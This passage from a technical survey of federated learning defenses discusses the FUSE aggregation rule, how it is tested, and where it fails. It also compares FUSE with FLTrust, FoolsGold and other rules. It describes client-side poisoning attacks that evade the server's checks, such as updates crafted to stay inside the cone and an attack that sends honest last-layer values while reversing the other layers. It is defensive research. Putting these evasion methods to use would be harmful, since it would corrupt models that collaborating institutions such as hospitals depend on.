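To test whether the cone mattered, Sun and colleagues replaced it in one MNIST experiment with BOBA's stricter requirement that the multipliers add up to one. Honest clients' losses were around 0.24, so fair training shrank their updates to about a quarter of their ordinary length, and the stricter model no longer fitted them. Under one attack that imitates the spread of honest updates, the stricter model caught 56% of malicious updates and rejected 18% of honest ones, while the cone caught all of the malicious updates and rejected almost no honest ones.

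Simple reversed updates gave the opposite result, with the stricter model catching 92% of them and the cone 58%. The cone's advantage therefore comes from its fit with fair training, not from being a better detector in general.

To violate the label assumption, Sun and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 client its own changes in lighting, rotation or image quality. FUSE rejected only 1.4% to 2.0% of honest updates, even though the trusted images had none of these changes. This is encouraging for hospitals with different scanners, but the tests altered familiar pictures rather than adding new kinds of cases. FUSE also did worse when clients trained for longer. With five local steps instead of one on MNIST, the share of attackers caught fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of honest updates rejected rose from 5% to 8%. Ordinary federated averaging often uses hundreds of local steps.

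### When the server does not know the number of attackers

FUSE needs an estimate of the number of attackers, and a cautious estimate harms honest clients. When Sun and colleagues set the estimate to four but included no attackers, the server rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round. High-loss clients kept only 53% to 79% of their influence. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, hardly showed this harm because it changed by less than three points.

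With one actual attacker on MNIST, the server still rejected 30% to 35% of honest updates. When the server underestimated the number of attackers, expecting two when there were four, worst-case accuracy on MNIST fell from 92% to 82%.

Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive threshold that rejects only clients with scores far above the median, rather than a fixed number of clients. Without an attack, it rejected 2.8% to 5.7% of honest updates, compared with 40% for the fixed number. But it caught only 71% to 79% of attackers, while a correctly chosen fixed number caught 88% to 97%. An operator that expects attacks to be rare should probably prefer the adaptive threshold, since a fixed number rejects honest clients in every round without an attack.

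### Attacks that pass the cone test

An attacker can stay inside the cone by combining the class updates in harmful proportions with a plausible mass. On CIFAR-10, such an attack reduced FUSE's final accuracy from 82% to 66%. Earlier in training, accuracy was between 13% and 21% when it should have been 54%. When the attacker exactly copied a high-loss honest client instead, accuracy stayed within one or two points of clean accuracy. This fits the argument that a server can't separate identical updates, but also shows that tolerating a copied outlier need not reduce accuracy much.

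A more serious attack exploits a shortcut that FUSE uses to save computation on the image tasks. The server tests only the model's last layer but aggregates the whole update. An attacker can send the honest average for the last layer and reversed, enlarged values for all the others. This made training collapse on all three image tasks. On MNIST, the server caught 29% of the attackers and rejected 28% of the honest clients, which is no better than chance. Removing the shortcut may not be enough, because training on CIFAR-10 still collapsed when the server tested every parameter.

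### Who chooses the trusted examples

FUSE uses trusted data more fairly than FLTrust in one respect. Each class has its own direction, so the server needs some examples of a rare class, but not in any particular proportion. In the earlier FLTrust example, the client with rare cases had a weight of 0.11 when those cases made up 10% of the server's data. Under FUSE, its update would lie inside the cone with a residual of zero, and the client would keep its full influence.

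This advantage disappears if the server has no examples of the rare class. The cone then contains only multiples of (1, 0), and the client's update of (0, 1) has a residual of 1, like a reversed update. Sun and colleagues gave the server examples of every class, so their tests do not cover this case. Unusual examples within a known class can cause a similar problem. The client that Krum rejected, for example, has a familiar label, but its extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes differ from everyone else's pictures.

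The amount of data is a smaller obstacle. Twenty examples per class came to 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 80 articles for AGNews. With a single example per class, worst-case accuracy on MNIST was still 90%, compared with 92% with 20. More examples mainly reduced the share of honest updates rejected, which on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.2% with 5 examples per class to 0.9% with 50.

FUSE assumes that the trusted examples are clean and that the attacker hasn't seen them. In practice the server's operator would choose them and may not know which rare cases exist. Members of a hospital consortium could each contribute some records, which would help the hospitals with unusual patients most. But a malicious member could contribute false labels, so someone independent would have to check the records. The hospitals would also have to share a little of the data that federated learning was meant to keep private.

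### Comparison of the rules

| Rule | Treatment of honest outliers | Information needed | Remaining influence of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romoa | Lower weight for as long as they differ; quick recovery from single alarms | Local steps and previous weights | About 39% of normal weight in the ten-client example; more if they poison only the last step |
| FoolsGold | Full weight if unique; typical clients lose weight | Each client's past updates | Full weight for a lone attacker or for Sybils that look different |
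| FLTrust | Weight depends on similarity to the server's data and can be zero | Clean, representative data | Up to half of a full sideways push |
| FedAA | Depends on distance from other clients | Distances between models and a trained agent | High under the most damaging attacks |
| Groups of similar clients (Singh and colleagues) | Kept if enough similar clients take part | Reliable groups with an honest majority in each | Can take over small groups |
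| FedVal | Can gain weight if they help a neglected group | Validation data with group labels | Damage that the validation data do not cover |
| FUSE | Usually kept if the server has examples of their classes | About 20 clean examples per class and the number of attackers | Harmful updates inside the cone or in untested layers |
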